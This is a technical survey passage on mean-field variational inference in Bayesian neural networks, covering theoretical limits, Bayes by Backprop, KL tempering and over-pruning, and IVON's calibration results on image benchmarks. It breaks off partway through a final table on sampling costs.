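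The explanations are compatible, and all of them may apply to a mean-field image classifier trained with augmentation. If cooling such a classifier helps, that is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism in the linear model. Matching the exact posterior also does not guarantee good predictions on every input. Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC networks were good at OOD detection but surprisingly poor on shifted data.

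### Gaps between training clusters

In linear regression the predictive variance can only grow with distance from the origin. A neural network should be able to do better, for instance by being certain near two clusters of training points and uncertain in the gap between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the simplest mean-field networks cannot always do this. Their Theorem 1 concerns a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. Then

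$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

if the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both endpoints. The same bound holds if the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at right angles and $r$ is closer to that plane than both endpoints. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two such clusters, it cannot exceed 0.02 anywhere in the covered part of the gap. No prior, optimiser or amount of training can change that, because the bound follows from the independence of the weights. It would also apply to the logit of a binary classifier with the same architecture, though all the paper's experiments are regressions.

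With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that such networks, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous non-negative variance function on a bounded set. But training did not find these solutions. In networks with 50 units per layer, the standard deviation between two clusters was often about ten times too small, and extra layers did not help. Even when training started from a posterior that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed it, so the objective must be at least partly responsible for the failure.

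This can do harm when predictive variance is used to choose which points to label. In a test on ship propulsion data, each step added the label of the point with the highest predictive variance to the training set. After 50 steps, a mean-field network with one hidden layer had a test error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 when the points were chosen at random. With exact inference in the corresponding infinitely wide network, choosing by variance gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice. With four hidden layers, the mean-field network's error was about the same either way (0.31 and 0.32), so its variances were no help in choosing points.

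*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more encouraging result for deeper networks. A mean-field network with three layers of 100 units was clearly more uncertain between two clusters than at them, though less so than HMC. This doesn't contradict the finding of Foong and colleagues, because they did not temper at all, whereas this experiment searched temperatures from 0.1 to 100 for a good balance between prior and data.

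### Very wide networks

In the linear example with 1,024 weights, the mean stayed correct while the variance returned to the prior. In wide neural networks, the mean can return to the prior too. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) considers regression on a fixed dataset with Gaussian noise of constant variance. The networks are fully connected, with any fixed depth and a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, and every hidden layer's output is divided by the square root of the width $M$. The activation function must be odd, meaning $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, as with tanh, and its slope must be bounded. Under these conditions, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as $M$ grows, but the exact posterior of the same network continues to fit the data.

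The reason lies in the KL term. The best posterior must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, and there is a limit to how well any network can fit a fixed dataset, so the KL divergence stays below a constant $C$ that does not depend on the width. That constant also limits the combined size of all the means. For one hidden layer and $D$ input dimensions, it follows that

$$\bigl\lVert\mathbb E_q[f(x)]\bigr\rVert\le\frac{2C}{\sqrt M}\left(1+\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

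The same argument bounds the prediction made with only the weight means, so dropping the variances at test time would not fix such a network. Training with the variances has already damaged the means.

The theorem's conditions are far from those of the image classifiers in use. For one hidden layer, the proof needs the width to be large compared with the square of the number of training points. For 50,000 images, that square is 2.5 billion. Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose for ordinary networks, but the actual convergence was faster than the bounds imply. With two training points at $-1$ and $+1$, the mean was within about 0.01 of the prior's at widths above 1,000.

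The result also does not extend to ReLU, the more common activation in image networks. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which the mean of a wide mean-field ReLU network stays away from the prior mean. In their regression experiments, ReLU networks still fitted the data worse as they got wider, sometimes without clearly approaching the prior. For classification with a logistic likelihood and an odd activation, they prove that the mean and variance of the logits converge to those of the prior, but only conjecture that the whole distribution converges.

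## Bayes by Backprop: learning a mean and a variance for every weight

The theorems on wide networks describe the best possible mean-field posterior, but a training algorithm has to find it. The best-known such algorithm is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues published in 2015. It remains a common baseline. Shen and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, and the 2026 *probly* benchmark tests it on unfamiliar images.

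### One training step

For every weight, the algorithm stores the mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$, which sets the standard deviation through the softplus function, $\sigma=\ln(1+e^{\rho})$, which is positive whatever value $\rho$ takes. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a noise value $\varepsilon$ for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Form the weights $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$.
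3. Run the training images through the network with these weights, and use ordinary backpropagation to compute $g$, the gradient of the negative log likelihood with respect to $w$.
4. Turn $g$ into gradients for $\mu$ and $\rho$, and move both a small step downhill.

For a Gaussian prior with precision $\tau=1/s^2$, the paper's general formulas for the last step simplify to

$$\Delta_\mu=g+\tau w,\qquad \Delta_\rho=\frac{(g+\tau w)\,\varepsilon-1/\sigma}{1+e^{-\rho}} .$$

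A weight with $\mu=0.5$ and $\rho=-2$ has $\sigma\approx0.127$, and a noise value of 1.5 gives $w\approx0.690$. If $g=2$ and $\tau=1$, then $\Delta_\mu\approx2.69$ and $\Delta_\rho\approx-0.46$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the mean falls to 0.4973 and $\rho$ rises slightly, which widens the distribution.

In the formula for $\Delta_\rho$, the KL term contributes $-1/\sigma$, which tends to widen the distribution, and the likelihood contributes $g\varepsilon$, which tends to narrow it. The updates for the mean and for $\rho$ use the same gradient $g$, so learning the variances needs no second backward pass. Even so, Blundell and colleagues found that each iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout.

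When training uses minibatches, the KL term should count once per pass through the data. The simplest way is to give each of the $M$ minibatches $1/M$ of it. Blundell and colleagues had good results with an uneven split, in which the first minibatch gets about half of the KL term, the second a quarter, and so on. The shares add up to 1, so the objective over a whole pass is still the ELBO.

### Results on handwritten digits

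The main classification test used MNIST and fully connected networks with two hidden layers. Blundell and colleagues trained on 50,000 digits, chose the settings on another 10,000, and measured the error on 10,000 test digits. They tried two priors, a single Gaussian and a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow.

| Test error by units per layer | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
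|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Gradient descent with dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With the Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop was no better than an unregularised point estimate, and it got worse as the network grew. With the mixture prior, it did about as well as dropout, and their best results differ by one misclassified test digit. The table has no point estimate trained with the mixture prior, so the improvement over plain gradient descent could come from the prior, the weight noise or both. It also gives only one error rate per network, so it doesn't show how the mean-only and averaged predictions compare.

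Blundell and colleagues used validation data to choose the widths of the prior. Learning the widths by gradient descent made results worse, because the prior's few parameters quickly adapted to the poor weights at the start of training and then kept the weights close to those values.

They also used the variances to shrink a trained network. They ranked its 2.4 million weights by signal-to-noise ratio, $|\mu|/\sigma$, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The test error stayed at 1.24% when they removed 75% of the weights, then rose to 1.29% with 95% removed and 1.39% with 98% removed.

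### Why the learned means differ from a MAP estimate

Let $L(w)$ be the total negative log likelihood of the $N$ training images, and let $h_j$ be the curvature of the average loss per image along weight $j$, so that the second derivative of $L$ is $Nh_j$. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion around the means gives

$$\mathbb E_q[L(w)]\approx L(\mu)+\frac12\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,N h_j(\mu).$$

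The first-order terms vanish because the noise has mean zero, and the cross terms vanish because the weights are independent. Adding the KL term, the part of the objective that depends on $\sigma_j$ is $\tfrac12\sigma_j^2(Nh_j+\tau)-\ln\sigma_j$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{N h_j+\tau}.$$

With 50,000 images and a prior precision of 25, a curvature of 0.002 gives a variance of $1/(100+25)$, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. A weight with zero curvature keeps the prior's standard deviation of 0.2. The formula is exact in linear regression and matches the harmonic mean of Odgers and colleagues.

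Putting these variances back into the objective leaves a function of the means alone:

$$L(\mu)+\frac{\tau}{2}\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac12\sum_j\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N h_j(\mu)}{\tau}\right).$$

The MAP estimate minimises the first two terms. The third penalises curvature, which pushes the means towards regions where the loss is flat. In the example, a weight with a curvature of 0.002 adds $\frac12\ln5\approx0.80$ and a flat one adds nothing. If 1,000 such curved weights could become flat, the objective would improve even if the training loss rose by nearly 0.016 per image. In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so the penalty is constant and the means equal the MAP estimate. In a neural network the means generally differ from the MAP estimate. The expansion fails if the noise is large enough to move a weight out of the region where the loss is roughly quadratic, or if negative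 curvature makes $Nh_j+\tau$ negative.

The formula also shows why it is sensible to prune weights by their signal-to-noise ratio. To second order, setting one weight to zero raises the penalised loss by about $\mu_j^2/2\sigma_j^2$, half the square of that ratio. This estimate depends on the variances, so it cannot be computed from the weight values alone.

A flatter solution can be more confident. In a binary classifier, the curvature from one image is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class, so it shrinks as confidence grows. Suppose there are ten training images of the same class, each with a single feature of 1, and the prior precision is 1. The MAP estimate of the weight is about 1.63, which gives a confidence of 0.84. The mean-field posterior has a mean of about 1.71 and a variance of about 0.43. The noise during training moves the mean towards higher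 confidence, so predicting with the mean alone gives 0.85. Averaging predictions over the posterior lowers the confidence to 0.83.

Sampling noise adds a second push towards flat regions, as Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, show. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ becomes unstable on a quadratic loss if the curvature exceeds $2/\alpha$. When training instead uses weight noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$ and averages $S$ samples per step, the limit is lower. For one weight at distance $m$ from the minimum, their theorem is equivalent to saying that a step lowers the loss on average only if the curvature is below

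$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(S m^2)} .$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 40 without noise but 20 when $m=\sigma/\sqrt S$. A larger variance or fewer samples therefore drives training out of sharper regions. Ghosh and colleagues trained means this way on CIFAR-10 in a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. The means had lower curvature and higher test accuracy than weights trained by ordinary gradient descent, and learned variances gave similar results. These findings support the idea that weight noise can produce better means, although the correlation between flatness and accuracy does not prove that one causes the other.

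### Noise as a limit on learned information

In *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) explain the benefit of weight noise without reference to curvature. They first fix the variance and imagine a model with two sets of weights. The clean weights follow the prior, and the noisy weights are the clean weights plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The labels depend only on the noisy weights. Finding the best point estimate of the clean weights, with Jensen's inequality to handle the noise, leads to exactly the mean-field objective, so mean-field training is equivalent to finding a point estimate in a noisier model.

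Any information that the clean weights hold about the data has to pass through the noisy ones. For $K$ weights this limits it to

$$\frac K2\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits},$$

the standard formula for the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, noise of 0.09 allows about 1.3 bits per weight and noise of 0.2 allows half a bit. If training also learns the variances, the imagined model needs a prior over them too, and the limit depends only on the factor that multiplies the KL term. It is 0.45 bits per weight at the standard factor of 1, 0.68 bits at 0.01 and 0.12 bits at 10.

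Kunze and colleagues tested the fixed-variance version on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network of six convolutional layers. As they increased the noise, the log likelihood fell on the training images and rose on the test images until the two met. Increasing the noise further made both worse. The experiment confirms that weight noise can prevent overfitting on a small dataset.

It does not confirm that the information limit is the reason. For the 2.4 million weights of the largest MNIST network above, 0.45 bits per weight is about 1.1 million bits. Storing all 50,000 training labels takes about 166,000 bits, so the limit alone would not stop the network from memorising every label. The bounds that link information to test error also assume exact inference in the noisy model, whereas the method finds a point estimate, as Kunze and colleagues acknowledge. In their image-reconstruction tests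 on MNIST, the prior and the number of layers affected performance even when the total capacity was the same.

### Noisy gradients and three remedies

Bayes by Backprop was hard to scale to larger networks, partly because weight noise makes the gradients noisy. Drawing separate weights for every image is expensive, so implementations usually draw one set per minibatch. All the images then share the same noise. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, show the consequence for a minibatch of $b$ images. The variance of the estimated average log likelihood is

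$$\frac1b\,\mathrm{Var}+\frac{b-1}{b}\,\mathrm{Cov},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance for one image and $\mathrm{Cov}$ the covariance between two. Shared noise makes the covariance positive, and larger minibatches do not reduce it. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.01, going from 128 images to 8,192 lowers the total only from 0.018 to 0.010. With independent noise, it would fall by a factor of 64.

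Their remedy, local reparameterization, moves the noise from the weights to the units. If a layer has independent Gaussian weights and its inputs are $a_i$, each of its outputs before the activation function is Gaussian with mean $\sum_i a_i\mu_i$ and variance $\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$. The algorithm can draw these outputs directly and independently for each image. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 1,000 random numbers per image instead of a million. In a test with a related form of Gaussian weight noise on MNIST, local reparameterization took 7.4 seconds per pass through the data, while drawing separate weights for each image took 1,635 seconds. After 100 passes, the gradient variance in the top layer was 1,200 with local reparameterization, 4,300 with shared noise and 59 without any noise. Local reparameterization therefore removed most of the variance that shared noise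 added, but the gradients were still much noisier than without weight noise.

Local reparameterization is exact only for fully connected layers. Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so their outputs are not independent. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) solves this by drawing one noise matrix per minibatch and randomly flipping its signs for each image, using one random sign per input and one per output of the layer. The flips remove most of the correlation between images, and because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, each image's noise still has the right distribution. With minibatches of 8,192 images, Bayes by Backprop needed about a third as many iterations with Flipout as with shared noise, but each iteration took about twice as long, so training was 1.5 times as fast overall.

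In a third approach, the network passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer instead of sampling weights. It treats each layer's outputs as independent Gaussians and samples only the final logits. *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (Schmitt and Roth, 2021) compares a mean-field posterior trained this way with a point estimate.

| Network and dataset | Method | Error | NLL | ECE |
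|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Point estimate | 7.97% | 0.428 | 0.057 |
| | Mean-field | 7.72% | 0.348 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Point estimate | 5.94% | 0.261 | 0.039 |
| | Mean-field | 5.63% | 0.256 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Point estimate | 27.38% | 1.266 | 0.133 |
| | Mean-field | 26.91% | 1.271 | 0.131 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. The mean-field networks made slightly fewer errors in all three cases, but on the ResNet-18 their NLL and ECE hardly differed from the point estimate's. Monte Carlo dropout had a lower NLL and ECE than both in every row. Training without sampled weights therefore did not give mean-field networks a clear advantage in calibration. On the ResNet-18, the mean-field version also took about six times as long per prediction.

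### A KL term that grows with the network

Less noisy gradients help an algorithm reach the best ELBO sooner, but they do not change which posterior has the best ELBO. In a large network, that posterior may predict poorly because every weight adds its own KL term.

Going from uniform guesses to perfect predictions on 50,000 images in ten classes lowers the total loss by $50{,}000\ln10\approx115{,}000$. In a ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million weights, narrowing each weight's standard deviation to 90% of the prior's adds about 0.0104 per weight to the KL divergence, or 116,000 in total. This would cancel the whole gain from perfect predictions, even if every mean stayed at zero. The best posterior therefore has to leave most weights very close to the prior, even if the data could determine them more precisely.

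*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) studies this imbalance in two-layer networks. As the number of neurons grows, the likelihood and the KL term stay balanced only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of training examples to neurons. A follow-up, *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (2024), therefore analyses an objective whose KL factor is inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

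### Over-pruning

Training can reduce the KL term by switching off entire hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found this in a network with 50 hidden units trained to predict Boston house prices. For each of 39 units, the incoming weights had returned to the prior, and the outgoing weight had a mean near zero and a tiny variance, so the unit had almost no effect on the output.

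Removing a unit can lower the KL term because a unit usually has many incoming weights and few outgoing ones. In the Boston data, a unit has 13 incoming weights, ignoring the bias, and one outgoing weight. With a prior standard deviation of 1, holding the outgoing weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 to the KL term. The 13 incoming weights then add nothing, which reduces the term by 10.4 if each had previously contributed 0.8. Removing the unit is therefore worthwhile unless keeping it improves the expected log likelihood by more than 6.3.

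During training on the Boston data, the objective kept improving while the averaged prediction eventually got worse, even on the training set, so the model was underfitting. To rule out a failure of the optimiser, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with 50 hidden units and started training from its true weights with small variances. Training still pruned many units, though fewer when there were more data points.

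Over-pruning also allows large weight variances to coexist with predictions that hardly vary. The incoming weights of a pruned unit have the full variance of the prior, but the outgoing weight multiplies their effect by almost zero.

Fixing the variances in advance prevents this, because the outgoing weight's variance can no longer shrink. Trippe and Turner compared fixed and learned variances on six small regression datasets, tuning the fixed noise level on held-out data. Fixed noise had better test log likelihood on four datasets, though only one of those differences was large. Learned variances beat a MAP estimate on five of the six. So weight noise usually helped, but learning a separate variance for each weight added little.

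Trippe and Turner suspect that over-pruning also explains why Blundell and colleagues could delete 95% of their weights with so little loss in performance. If so, the KL term had already made the deleted weights useless. The MNIST results cannot confirm or rule this out, because they do not show how well the network would have performed if training had made use of those weights.

### Down-weighting the KL term

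The most common workaround is tempering, which multiplies the KL term by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. Kingma and colleagues divided the KL term by 3 in one version of their method, which seemed to prevent underfitting and beat the other dropout methods they tested. In *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, which gives an early version of the theorem on wide networks, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) suggest that tempering may work by undoing the excessive pull towards the prior.

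The change also alters what the method approximates. Minimising $L+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as minimising $L/\lambda+\mathrm{KL}$, which is the correct objective for a dataset containing every image $1/\lambda$ times. With $\lambda=0.1$, training treats 50,000 images as 500,000, and the variance formula becomes

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{N h_j/\lambda+\tau}.$$

In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the weight with a curvature of 0.002 falls from 0.09 to 0.031, and to 0.003 with $\lambda=0.001$. The standard deviation of a weight with zero curvature stays at 0.2 in both cases. Down-weighting therefore reduces uncertainty only for weights that the data provide some information about.

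Wenzel and colleagues point out that only $\lambda=1$ minimises the divergence from the true posterior. In early 2020, they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well without some such adjustment. Some factors are partly justified, such as the 1/5 and 1/10 that one of their listed variational papers used to account for data augmentation. A factor that depends on the number of neurons is harder to justify this way, because networks of different widths would then count the same data a different number of times.

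Down-weighting also does not reliably produce good uncertainty estimates. *BALI* (2024) reports Bayes by Backprop with three factors on small synthetic datasets. Large factors led to underfitting and small ones to overconfidence.

A temporary reduction compromises the Bayesian interpretation less. In their regression experiments, Schmitt and Roth used a factor of 0.01 for the first 100 passes through the data, 0.1 for the next 50 and 1 for the last 50. Training therefore ended on the true ELBO, but the solution may still have depended on the earlier stages.

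### Small initial variances

Bayes by Backprop is also sensitive to the initial variances. In a layer with 1,200 inputs of size 1, weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives each output noise with a standard deviation of about 6.9, which can drown out the signal before the network has learned anything. Trippe and Turner therefore followed Blundell and colleagues in starting with very small variances, and set the initial standard deviation to 0.0001. Training then starts almost as it would for a point estimate.

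Starting with small variances does not change the ELBO, so training can still approximate the posterior if the variances have time to grow. With plain gradient descent, this can take very long, because when $\sigma$ is small, the KL term raises $\rho$ by only about one learning rate per pass through the data. Growing from a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 0.09 requires $\rho$ to rise from about $-9.2$ to $-2.4$, which takes nearly 7,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam rescales its steps and can be much faster. If training stops before the variances have grown, they mostly reflect their initial value and the length of training, and the averaged prediction will be close to the mean-only one whatever the true posterior is.

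## IVON: the same trained means with and without their variances

Bayes by Backprop learns each variance by small gradient steps. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), Shen and colleagues' 2024 optimiser, computes each variance directly from a running estimate of the curvature of the loss. It takes about as much compute as ordinary training and works on networks as large as a ResNet-50. Shen and colleagues report both the mean-only and the averaged predictions for thirteen combinations of network and image dataset, so their results show how much of each gain comes from the means and how much from the variances.

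### One step of IVON

For every weight, IVON stores a mean $\mu$, a curvature estimate $h$ and a running average $g$ of past gradients. The user chooses a weight decay $\delta$, an initial curvature $h_0$, and the factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the average loss $\bar\ell$, normally the number of training images $N$. Each step computes

$$\begin{aligned}
w&=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \hat g=\nabla\bar\ell(w)\\
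\hat h&=\hat g\,(w-\mu)/\sigma^2\\
g&\leftarrow\beta_1 g+(1-\beta_1)\,\hat g\\
h&\leftarrow\beta_2 h+(1-\beta_2)\,\hat h+\tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2\,\frac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+\delta}\\
\mu&\leftarrow\mu-\alpha\,\frac{\bar g+\delta\mu}{h+\delta}\\
\sigma&\leftarrow\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}
\end{aligned}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\bar g$ is $g$ corrected for having started at zero.

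The first line is the same as in Bayes by Backprop: add Gaussian noise to the weights and compute the gradient there. The second line turns that gradient into an estimate of curvature. Suppose the loss along one weight is quadratic, with slope $a$ at the mean and curvature $c$. The gradient at the noisy weight is then $a+c\sigma\varepsilon$, so

$$\hat h=\frac{a\varepsilon}{\sigma}+c\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

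The first term averages to zero and the second to $c$. But a single estimate is very noisy. With $\sigma=0.0063$, a slope of only 0.01 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.6. IVON therefore averages the estimates over many steps, roughly 100,000 with the $\beta_2$ of about 0.99999 that Shen and colleagues recommend.

Individual estimates can be negative, and a negative $h+\delta$ would make the variance meaningless. The last term in the update of $h$ prevents this. Writing $u=h+\delta$ and $r=1-\beta_2$, we can rearrange the update as

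$$u_{\text{new}}=\frac{u^2+\bigl(u+r(\hat h-h)\bigr)^2}{2u}\ \ge\ \frac u2 ,$$

so $h+\delta$ can at most halve in one step and never reaches zero.

The mean then takes a step like that of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, whereas Adam divides it by the square root of its running average. IVON also divides the penalty $\delta\mu$ along with the gradient, so the means converge to a point where $\delta\mu$ and the gradient averaged over the weight noise sum to zero, regardless of the divisors. This makes $\delta$ equivalent to a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda\delta$, while the decay in AdamW is not equivalent to such a prior. With 50,000 images and $\delta=0.0002$, the prior precision is 10 and the prior standard deviation is about 0.32.

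Setting $\lambda=N$ in the last line gives $\sigma^2=1/(Nh+N\delta)$, the same variance that the second-order expansion of the ELBO gave for Bayes by Backprop. Increasing $\lambda$ with $\delta$ fixed shrinks all the variances by the same factor, which makes the posterior cold.

### A cheaper curvature estimate than VOGN's

IVON's closest predecessor is VOGN (variational online Gauss-Newton), which Osawa and colleagues applied to ImageNet in 2019. VOGN estimates curvature by squaring each image's gradient and averaging the squares. This estimate is never negative, but it requires extra computation because deep learning software normally computes only the average gradient of a minibatch. VOGN also adds a damping constant that is not part of the variational objective.

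Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in 0.68 hours with VOGN and 0.38 hours with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), AdamW or IVON. Their language models with 125 and 355 million weights took about a fifth longer to train with IVON than with AdamW.

IVON's estimate takes less computation than the per-image squares and did not lower quality. With everything else equal, it gave an accuracy of 92.6% and an NLL of 0.219, compared with 92.4% and 0.226 for the per-image squares. Squaring the minibatch's average gradient gave only 88.8% and 0.464. If the gradients of 50 images are independent and average to zero, the square of their average is 50 times smaller than the average of their squares, so using it can badly underestimate the curvature and make the variances too large.

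### Two gains, measured separately

The table shows seven of the thirteen comparisons. Each cell gives SGD first, then IVON's mean-only prediction, then the average over 64 sampled networks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.6 / 77.3 / 77.5 | 0.917 / 0.884 / 0.869 | 0.038 / 0.035 / 0.022 |
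| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 / 74.5 / 75.1 | 1.083 / 1.284 / 0.912 | 0.113 / 0.152 / 0.021 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 74.2 / 75.2 / 75.8 | 1.204 / 1.149 / 0.884 | 0.137 / 0.136 / 0.030 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 61.4 / 62.4 / 62.7 | 1.811 / 1.776 / 1.528 | 0.138 / 0.150 / 0.019 |
| PreResNet-110, TinyImageNet | 59.4 / 60.9 / 61.3 | 2.040 / 1.584 / 1.550 | 0.176 / 0.053 / 0.049 |
| DenseNet-121, TinyImageNet | 56.6 / 58.5 / 58.9 | 1.913 / 1.675 / 1.644 | 0.126 / 0.046 / 0.035 |
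| ResNet-20, TinyImageNet | 51.1 / 50.7 / 50.9 | 1.989 / 2.014 / 2.017 | 0.020 / 0.020 / 0.060 |

Over all thirteen cases, IVON's means alone raise accuracy over SGD by 0.8 percentage points on average, and the variances add another 0.4. The variances matter more for calibration, lowering the ECE by 0.048 on average, compared with 0.013 for the means. That 0.013 comes entirely from two networks, the PreResNet-110 and the DenseNet-121 on TinyImageNet. In the other eleven cases, the mean-only prediction is on average slightly worse calibrated than SGD.

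ImageNet follows the general pattern, with four fifths of the accuracy gain coming from the means and four fifths of the ECE gain from averaging. SGD's ECE varied by 0.009 between runs, so the small difference in ECE between SGD and the mean-only prediction could be due to chance.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the means alone have clearly worse NLL and ECE than SGD, but the averaged prediction is much better than both. Weight noise probably moved the means towards higher confidence, as it did in the one-weight classifier with ten training images. For an image of the first class with a logit of 4, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that logit is $1-0.982=0.018$ without noise. If weight noise gives the logit a variance of 4, the average probability is 0.924 and the average gradient is 0.076, about four times as large. The larger gradient raises the means further, so a prediction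 from the means alone is then overconfident.

Noise has the reverse effect on images that the network gets wrong. At a logit of $-2$, the same variance weakens the pull towards the correct label from 0.881 to 0.777. This is roughly equivalent to lowering the image's target from 1 to 0.90, which *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) calls adaptive label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the target by the same amount for every image. Adaptive smoothing reduces the pressure on the network to memorise odd or mislabelled images, which should make the means less overconfident.

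This second effect may have dominated in the PreResNet-110 and the DenseNet-121 on TinyImageNet, where the means alone removed most of the calibration error. Depth alone cannot explain this, because the same two networks gained little from the means on CIFAR-100. Averaging the predictions of the sampled networks lowered NLL on TinyImageNet by only about 0.03, so those predictions were probably similar by the end of training.

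### A case where averaging makes calibration worse

For the ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, averaging triples the ECE from 0.020 to 0.060. The averaged prediction is very likely underconfident, although ECE alone does not show the direction of the error. A classifier's average confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the mean-only prediction has an average confidence between 48.7% and 52.7%. If the averaged prediction, which gets 51% of the labels correct, were overconfident by 6 points throughout, its average confidence would be about 57%, and averaging would have raised confidence by at least 4 points. Averaging normally lowers confidence, so an average confidence of about 45% is much more likely.

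The NLL hardly changes because it is not very sensitive to calibration errors of this size. If we look only at whether the top label is correct, a confidence of 45% with an accuracy of 51% adds about 0.007 to the NLL. The measured NLL rose by 0.003.

This network has only 272,000 weights for 100,000 training images and cannot easily memorise them. It was already well calibrated under SGD, so there was no overconfidence for the variances to correct. On CIFAR-100, where the same architecture was overconfident under SGD, averaging lowered ECE from 0.069 with the means alone to 0.018.

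### The choice of point estimate

IVON's lead looks much larger against AdamW. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, AdamW reached only 64.1% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.278, far behind SGD. Shen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but AdamW probably had almost no regularisation. They gave every optimiser a weight decay of 0.0002 on the smaller datasets. Their software, PyTorch, multiplies AdamW's decay by the learning rate, which was at most 0.002 here. That would shrink the weights by only about 4% over 200,000 steps, so SGD is the fairer baseline.

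On ImageNet, AdamW with a decay of 0.1 finished 2.3 points behind IVON. This gap may also depend on the setup, since SGD, AdamW and IVON all reached similar test accuracy in the ImageNet experiments of *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025).

### Where the better means come from

IVON differs from SGD in scaling each step by the curvature as well as in adding noise to the weights during training. AdaHessian is a partial control because it also scales its steps by estimated curvature but trains a point estimate. On CIFAR-100 with a PreResNet-110, AdaHessian had an accuracy of 72.4% and an ECE of 0.194, both worse than SGD's. Curvature scaling alone is therefore unlikely to explain why IVON's mean weights predict better than SGD's weights, although Shen and colleagues had tuned AdaHessian only for a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

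The remaining candidate is the noise, which lowers the highest curvature at which training stays stable. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with fixed Gaussian noise at three learning rates. At every learning rate, larger variances and fewer noise samples per training step led to flatter solutions, until training diverged from too much noise. Heavier-tailed noise gave even flatter solutions and higher test accuracy.

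They found the same tendency in IVON. Lower temperatures, which shrink the variances, let training settle where curvature is higher relative to IVON's step sizes. A user who lowers the temperature to get sharper predictions may therefore lose some of the benefit that the variances bring to the means.

However, the flattest solution is not always the best. Shen and colleagues found that averaging over several noise samples per training step improved both accuracy and NLL for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, although fewer samples should give a flatter solution. More samples also make the gradient and curvature estimates more accurate, which may have outweighed the loss of flatness. The main comparison of accuracy and flatness by Ghosh and colleagues used a squared-error loss, so it is not evidence about the calibration of networks trained on the log likelihood.

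### How many samples to average

In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives that need less compute than 64 samples on the original ImageNet networks. The 64-sample row in the table repeats the earlier result of Shen and colleagues.

| Prediction, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Relative time | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
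|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | 1 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 0.035 |
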